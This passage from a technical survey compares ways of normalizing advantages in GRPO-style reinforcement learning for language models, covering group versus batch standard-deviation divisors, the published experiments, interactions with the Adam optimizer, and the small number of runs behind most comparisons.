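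Another approach keeps the stated confidence out of the advantage. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reserve two tokens in the vocabulary and read the confidence from their relative probability. This number is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so training can reduce its squared error directly instead of sampling a number and rewarding it. They still standardize the rewards for the answer and for the written analysis of its uncertainty, but this doesn't rescale the error that trains the confidence.

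## Experiments that compare the corrections

Most proposed corrections to GRPO's advantages change the divisor, and some also change the subtracted mean. The table lists four combinations, where $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ are the standard deviations within a group and across a batch.

| Mean | Divisor | Advantage | Biases removed or kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Group standard deviation | $(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma_{\text{group}}$ | Keeps the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts, the inflated near-ties, the cancelled coefficients on secondary rewards and the overconfident forecasts |
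| Group | Batch standard deviation | $(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ | Removes nearly all of these biases if rewards vary enough across the batch |
| Group | None | $r_i-\bar r$ | Removes them all, but the size of the update depends on the reward's unit |
| Batch | Batch standard deviation | $(r_i-\bar r_{\text{batch}})/\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ | Removes nearly all of them, but differences in difficulty between prompts add noise |

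GRPO uses the first combination and Dr. GRPO the third. The last comes from a method called REINFORCE++. Ignoring the averaging over answer length, subtracting the batch mean barely changes the expected direction of the update on a prompt. But the batch mean, like the fixed baseline of 0.5, is a poor estimate of the average reward on very easy and very hard prompts, so the updates on those prompts are noisier.

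Developers also calculate the batch standard deviation in different ways. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) use the standard deviation of the centred advantages. Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, who catalogued the conflicting advice on these techniques, use the standard deviation of the rewards themselves. Suppose half the prompts in a batch have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 for the rewards but 0.3 for the centred advantages in large groups. This choice changes the size of the whole update but not the balance between prompts.

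Software often computes the standard deviation over a minibatch, the part of a batch used for one update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these statistics are noisy when minibatches are small. Small minibatches also cause a problem under group centring. If a minibatch holds only one group, its standard deviation is that group's, so the method becomes GRPO again. With a few groups per minibatch, the method falls between GRPO and normalization over the whole batch.

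### Pass/fail rewards in mathematics

Mistral compared group normalization, minibatch normalization and no normalization. It found that the choice had no significant effect on benchmark scores or on the growth in answer length, and used minibatch normalization for all its experiments. In its later tests, Mistral made one update per batch, so the minibatch was the whole batch. In the final training of its larger model, a batch held between about 2,000 and 8,000 answers. Mistral doesn't name the model or give the number of runs in its description of the comparison.

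Mistral's choice of problems may have hidden an effect of dividing by the group standard deviation. Mistral sampled 16 answers to each problem and dropped the problems that a model never solved or solved very often. This filtering cut its mathematics data from 501,000 problems to 38,000. While training the larger model, Mistral also made the data harder as the model improved, partly by removing problems the model had completely solved. If the remaining success rates lay between 20% and 80%, the group standard deviation would range only from 0.4 to 0.5 in large groups. Dividing by it would change the relative weight of two problems by at most a quarter.

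Mistral's reward was mostly pass/fail but had some shaping terms. An answer in the required format earned 0.1, and a correct one earned 0.9 more. The model could also gain 0.1 for keeping to the user's language and lose up to 0.1 for running close to the length limit. Mistral's published formula excludes only groups whose rewards are all equal, so a group of eight wrong answers would stay in the batch if one of them broke the format rules. That answer's advantage would be −2.65 with group normalization, but only about −0.22 with a batch standard deviation of 0.4. If the comparison used this reward, the earlier results on shaping terms suggest there should have been a difference. Perhaps there were few such groups because nearly every answer soon met the format and language rules.

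Liu and colleagues at Alibaba did find differences. They trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, mostly in their base versions, on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems. The easy set came from GSM8K and the lowest level of MATH, and the harder ones came from DeepMath. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight answers per prompt, and they tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

With rewards of 0 and 1, training with group normalization was more stable and performed better by the end than training with no normalization or full batch normalization. Full batch normalization uses both the mean and the standard deviation of the batch, and training with it often collapsed when most answers in a batch had the same reward. It worked when the rewards were −1 and 1 instead, and Liu and colleagues conclude that normalization is sensitive to the reward scale.

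The formula doesn't support this conclusion. Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 replaces each reward $r$ with $2r - 1$, which also turns the batch mean $m$ into $2m - 1$ and the standard deviation $s$ into $2s$. The advantage is then

$$\frac{(2r-1)-(2m-1)}{2s} = \frac{r-m}{s}$$

which is exactly what it was before. A constant in the denominator would make a tiny difference, and the published settings include no KL penalty whose relative strength could have changed. The improvement must therefore have come from something else, such as chance variation between runs or another part of the software that treats the two kinds of reward differently.

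On the easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly uniform, so dividing by their small standard deviation produced very large gradients. Removing the division made training more stable. On the hard problems, the division made little difference. Liu and colleagues then kept the group mean and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the whole batch's. The batch-wide standard deviation did better on both model sizes.

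Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of dividing by the batch standard deviation to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. The variance of the rewards across a batch is the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' means, so the batch standard deviation is usually larger than a group's. In the example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the batch standard deviation is 0.5, while each mixed group's is about 0.3 when groups are large. Switching from the group to the batch standard deviation then multiplies every advantage by about 0.6 and leaves the balance between prompts unchanged. Liu and colleagues kept the learning rate at one value, so part of the benefit they measured may come from the smaller step.

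Their results also point in the opposite direction from those of Ge and colleagues, who found on GSM8K that dividing by the group's standard deviation worked best and not dividing at all worked worst. The studies used different models and measured different things, but both included easy problems with pass/fail rewards, so the type of reward cannot explain the disagreement.

Liu and colleagues recommend Lite PPO, which normalizes rewards with the group mean and batch standard deviation and averages the loss over all tokens. It did better than GRPO and DAPO on the base models, and on the smaller one both of those methods collapsed soon after peaking. The comparison changes several things at once, since Lite PPO also leaves out DAPO's filter, altered clipping and length penalty.

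### The large-compute study

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest comparison, as part of a study by researchers at Meta and several universities that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems with rewards of +1 and −1, using 48 prompts per batch and 16 answers to each. They scored each run on 1,000 problems held out from the same dataset, with 16 attempts per problem, and fitted a curve to the pass rate:

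$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, $R_C$ is the pass rate at that point, and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A change in method can therefore raise the ceiling or let the model approach it with less compute.

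Khatri and colleagues got similar results whether they divided centred advantages by the group's standard deviation, divided them by the batch's, or left them undivided. They chose the batch version as theoretically sound and "marginally better". Other choices had much larger effects. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, which brings the token probabilities from the sampling and training software closer together, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's clipped loss with either of two alternatives also raised it by a large margin.

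Each of these first comparisons used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The team then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs approached a similar performance ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. The team reports that the longer runs also supported normalizing by the batch standard deviation.

Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times to measure how much results vary by chance. The fitted ceilings differed by at most 0.015 in either direction, and the researchers treat 0.02, or two percentage points of pass rate, as the margin of error. In the tests by Ge and colleagues, the group divisor gained between 1.1 and 2.6 points over the batch divisor, so an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed here. The fits in the first comparisons also leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. With one evaluation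 every 100 steps, a run of 4,000 GPU-hours leaves fewer than 20 points from which to estimate three numbers.

The same study suggests that the weighting of prompts can matter when it changes enough. Permanently removing problems that the model had solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling. Removing them sets the weight of easy prompts to zero, a much larger change than any of the divisors makes. Varying the group size from 8 to 32, with the total number of answers fixed, left the curves essentially unchanged.

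### Judges, search rankings and partial credit

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, test the division with a graded reward on models trained for writing, instruction following and decision support. Before training, a language model writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and another writes small programs that check explicit requirements, such as a word limit. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and scores the whole answer out of 10. The reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, combines the marks and the score with the share of checks the answer passes.

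Weng and colleagues compared two training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One used standardized advantages, and the other centred the advantages and multiplied them by 6 instead of dividing by the standard deviation. The runs began alike, but the second then improved faster, both in training reward and on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and reached a higher peak. They present the comparison as a diagnostic, with a different judge from their main experiments, and show one curve for each method.

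Multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing every group by a standard deviation of one sixth, or about 0.17. A group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 gets advantages of about 0.3 in size instead of 1, and a group with a standard deviation of 0.3 gets about 1.8. Weng and colleagues expect answers to the same prompt to become closer in overall quality as training goes on. If that also narrows the spread of rewards, the two methods' results should diverge late in training, as they did.

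They also measured how reliable the small gaps are by scoring the same 16 answers to each of 100 prompts ten times. The sign of an answer's advantage flipped between scorings 18.6% of the time without the programmed checks and 11.8% with them. The answers to each prompt differed in which requirements they met, so signs might well flip more often in groups of more similar answers. An advantage that changes sign when the same text is scored again is mostly noise, and in near-tied groups the division gives that noise as much weight as a large gap gets in other groups.

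Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, report a similar problem in a task with two roles. One model learns both to expand search queries and to add useful words to documents before anyone searches them. Each role's rewards depend on what the model does in the other, so this resembles training two cooperating agents. Because trying every combination of expanded queries and documents would take far too long, the software draws one version of each document at random, scores all the queries against that collection, and repeats. An answer's reward is its average score on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results.

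This average has a random error with a variance of around 0.00001, or a standard deviation of about 0.003. If all the versions of a text are equally good, their scores differ only by this error, and dividing by the standard deviation makes it more than 300 times larger. Full batch normalization avoids this but has a different problem, because some queries are much easier than others. Suppose two versions of an easy query score 0.90 and 0.92 in a batch with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Their advantages are +2.00 and +2.08, so one update reinforces both almost equally and does little to favor the better one.

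Liu and colleagues only centred the advantages, then multiplied them by different factors for queries, relevant documents and irrelevant documents. The factors kept the irrelevant documents, which are the most numerous, from dominating the update. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for at most 300 steps on NFCorpus, a medical dataset, and measured NDCG with a search engine that matches words (BM25) and one that matches meanings (BGE).

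| Training | BM25 | BGE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.363 | 0.371 |
| Three alternatives: group normalization, batch normalization, and centring without the factors | 0.364 to 0.376 | 0.348 to 0.374 |
| Centring with the factors | 0.403 | 0.384 |

Removing the division cannot explain this gain by itself, because centring without the factors did no better than 0.376 and 0.374. The balance between the roles mattered at least as much. The two changes may also address the same problem. Adding words to an irrelevant document probably has little effect on the ranking, so groups of such documents would contain many near-ties.

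Training on individual reasoning steps gives another reason to leave out the division. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model, a network that judges each step of a solution, to find the first mistake in a wrong answer. In a sample of 3,000 wrong answers, 88% began with at least one correct step, and the steps before the first mistake made up 34% of the answer on average. The method gives every token in a correct answer a value of 1. In a wrong answer, it gives tokens before the first mistake a value of $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and the remaining tokens a value of 0. To centre these values, it averages them within each answer, averages those means across the group, and subtracts the group mean from every token's value.

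They drop the standard deviation on the grounds that it could be extremely large in some cases. It can't exceed 0.5, because the averages lie between 0 and 1, and the problem is dividing by it when it is small. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the correct part covers 30% of the tokens in four answers and 40% in the other four. The answers' averages are then 0.15 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.175 and a standard deviation of 0.025. Centring gives +0.325 to the tokens before the mistake and −0.175 to those after it. Dividing by 0.025 would turn these into +13 and −7. The usual limit of 2.65 for groups of eight doesn't apply here, because single tokens' values can lie far outside the range of the answers' averages.

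Graded rewards can also do harm without the division. *Magistral* reports training a 24-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a reward for the share of tests passed instead of for passing all of them. Training discarded only a third as much data, because fewer groups had the same reward for every answer, but after 250 steps the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. Mistral used minibatch normalization, so magnifying small reward differences within groups probably didn't cause the lower score. Mistral suggests that partial credit may reward incorrect solutions for the wrong reasons.

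### Whether the type of reward explains the results

The divisor may matter little with pass/fail rewards and more with graded ones, which would reconcile these findings. The table lists the comparisons above.

| Study | Reward | Model | Runs per method | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Correctness, possibly with small bonuses | Not named | Not given | No significant difference |
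| Khatri and colleagues | Pass/fail, mathematics | 8B model | One, with an error margin from three runs of ScaleRL | All similar, batch divisor slightly ahead |
| Liu and colleagues, Alibaba | Pass/fail, mathematics | Qwen3-4B and 8B | Apparently one | Group mean with batch divisor |
| Weng and colleagues | Graded, open-ended tasks | 7B model based on Qwen | One | No division |
| Liu and colleagues, retrieval | Graded, search rankings | Qwen2.5-7B | Not given | No division, with a factor for each role |

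The arithmetic supports this explanation. With pass/fail rewards and groups of 16, as Khatri and colleagues used, the standard deviation of a mixed group lies between 0.24 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of about two at most. Graded rewards have no such limit. If one group has a standard deviation of 0.3 and another 0.003, the division changes their relative weight by a factor of 100.

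The best test would remove the division under both kinds of reward while holding everything else fixed. The study of diversity and quality described earlier comes closest. In that study, removing the division mattered only when the rewards were noisy.

Yet the type of reward is only a rough guide to how the choice of divisor affects training. Ge and colleagues and the Alibaba team both found differences with pass/fail mathematics, but in opposite directions. A pass/fail reward with a small length penalty is technically graded, and the experiments with shaping terms produced some of the most severe failures. The averaged reward for recommendations was also graded, but dividing by the group's standard deviation did no visible harm in the main test. Two things matter more directly: how much the standard deviation varies between groups in the same batch, and whether small gaps between rewards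 are informative. Developers can measure both before choosing a divisor by logging each group's standard deviation and scoring some answers twice.

The studies in the table also differ in ways other than the type of reward. Both studies with graded rewards adopt centring as part of their own method, and authors rarely publish a test in which their design choice made no difference. Neither study gives results for a pass/fail reward in the same setup. The two studies that found little or no difference come from developers with far more compute, who were choosing between existing methods and had no particular stake in the result.

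### Optimizers that undo the change

Part of the difference between two normalizers is the overall size of the update, and the optimizer may cancel this part. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the parameter by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

In Adam, multiplying every gradient by a constant $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by $c$, so the step stays the same as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible. Multiplying all advantages by 6, as Weng and colleagues do, therefore has almost no effect except to make their small KL penalty relatively weaker. The batch standard deviation is also a single factor for the whole batch, so if it stayed constant during training, dividing by it would be equivalent to not dividing.

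In practice, the batch standard deviation changes during training, and Adam takes time to adapt. Adam averages squared gradients over about $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, where $\beta_2$ is a setting. Weng and colleagues set it to 0.98, which gives about 50 steps. The common value of 0.999 gives about 1,000 steps, which is longer than many of these experiments. If the success rate on every prompt rises from 50% to 95%, the typical size of the centred advantages in large groups falls from 0.5 to 0.22. Without a divisor, the updates gradually shrink unless Adam has time to enlarge them again. Dividing by the batch standard deviation keeps the updates the same size. The two methods then differ mostly in their learning-rate schedules.

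The comparison also depends on the constant $\epsilon$ in the optimizer's denominator. When a parameter's gradient is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the denominator is nearly constant, so the step scales with the advantages. To avoid this problem, Khatri and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ instead of the usual $10^{-8}$. A study that kept the usual value could find a difference between normalizers that disappears at $10^{-15}$.

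One of Khatri and colleagues' own results suggests that the overall size of the update can still matter. They compared averaging the loss over all prompts in a batch with averaging it over only those with mixed groups, without sampling replacements. Unanimous groups contribute no gradient in either case, so only the divisor changes. If 40% of the groups are unanimous, leaving them out makes the update 1.67 times as large. In their experiment, leaving them out raised the ceiling. Either this factor, which varies from batch to batch, affects training in a way that Adam doesn't cancel, or the result was partly due to chance.

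Dividing by the group standard deviation changes the balance between prompts, which Adam cannot undo. It also makes the advantages larger overall, by a factor of at least two with rewards of 0 and 1. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to rescale the advantages so that the total update has the same size under every method, or tune the learning rate for each method. The published comparisons mostly use a single learning rate. Khatri and colleagues kept it at 0.0000005 after a warm-up, and Liu and colleagues at Alibaba used 0.000001. Ge and colleagues tuned it for training without the division and used the result for every method. This should favour the version without the division, but that version still lost.

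### Few runs and small tests

Run-to-run variation makes most of these differences hard to interpret. In the experiments by Ge and colleagues, results from different random seeds had standard deviations between 0.4 and 1.5 points. If the standard deviation is one point, then by the standard calculation it takes about 16 runs of each method to detect a true difference of one point 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. With three runs of each, the true difference would have to be about 2.3 points to be detected as often.

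Comparing three normalizers with 16 runs each would take about 180,000 GPU-hours if each run took 3,500 to 4,000, as the shorter runs by Khatri and colleagues did. That is nearly half of their entire compute budget. Smaller models make repeated runs feasible, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better early in training fell behind with more compute, and many of the other comparisons stop after 300 to 500 steps, which may be too early to show this.

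The shaded bands on the accuracy curves published by Liu and colleagues at Alibaba show how much accuracy fluctuates within an 11-step window of the same run. Readers could mistake them for variation across repeated runs, but the published configuration lists a single random seed.

Small benchmarks add more noise. If a model attempts each of 30 AIME problems once, with a 50% chance of solving each, its score has a standard error of nine points. Averaging 16 attempts per problem reduces this to 2.3 points, which is still larger than most of the gaps between normalizers. Khatri and colleagues used 1,000 problems with 16 attempts at each, which reduces this error to less than half a point. But their problems come from the same dataset as the training problems, so the result is weaker evidence about performance on other kinds of task.

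Most of the experiments that find a difference use Qwen models. Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, warn that their conclusions may vary across model families because pretraining differs. A base model that already solves most of the training problems produces many unanimous groups and a small batch standard deviation, while a weaker model produces more mixed groups on the same problems, so the same normalizer affects the two models differently. Mistral's null result comes from outside the Qwen family, but one such report is not enough to separate the effect of the model from that of the data.

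### What developers use

The published recipes disagree as much as the experiments do. DeepSeek's original recipe divides by the group's standard deviation. The recipes for Mistral's models and the CT-scan model divide by the standard deviation across a minibatch or batch. NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron 3.5 Super does not divide at all.

The batch standard deviation is the divisor best supported by large training runs. Khatri and colleagues used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. The run stayed stable and closely followed the curve fitted to its first half. They also used it to train a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, for about 50,000 GPU-hours. They did not repeat either run with another divisor, so the results show that the batch standard deviation works in long training runs, but not that it works better than the alternatives.
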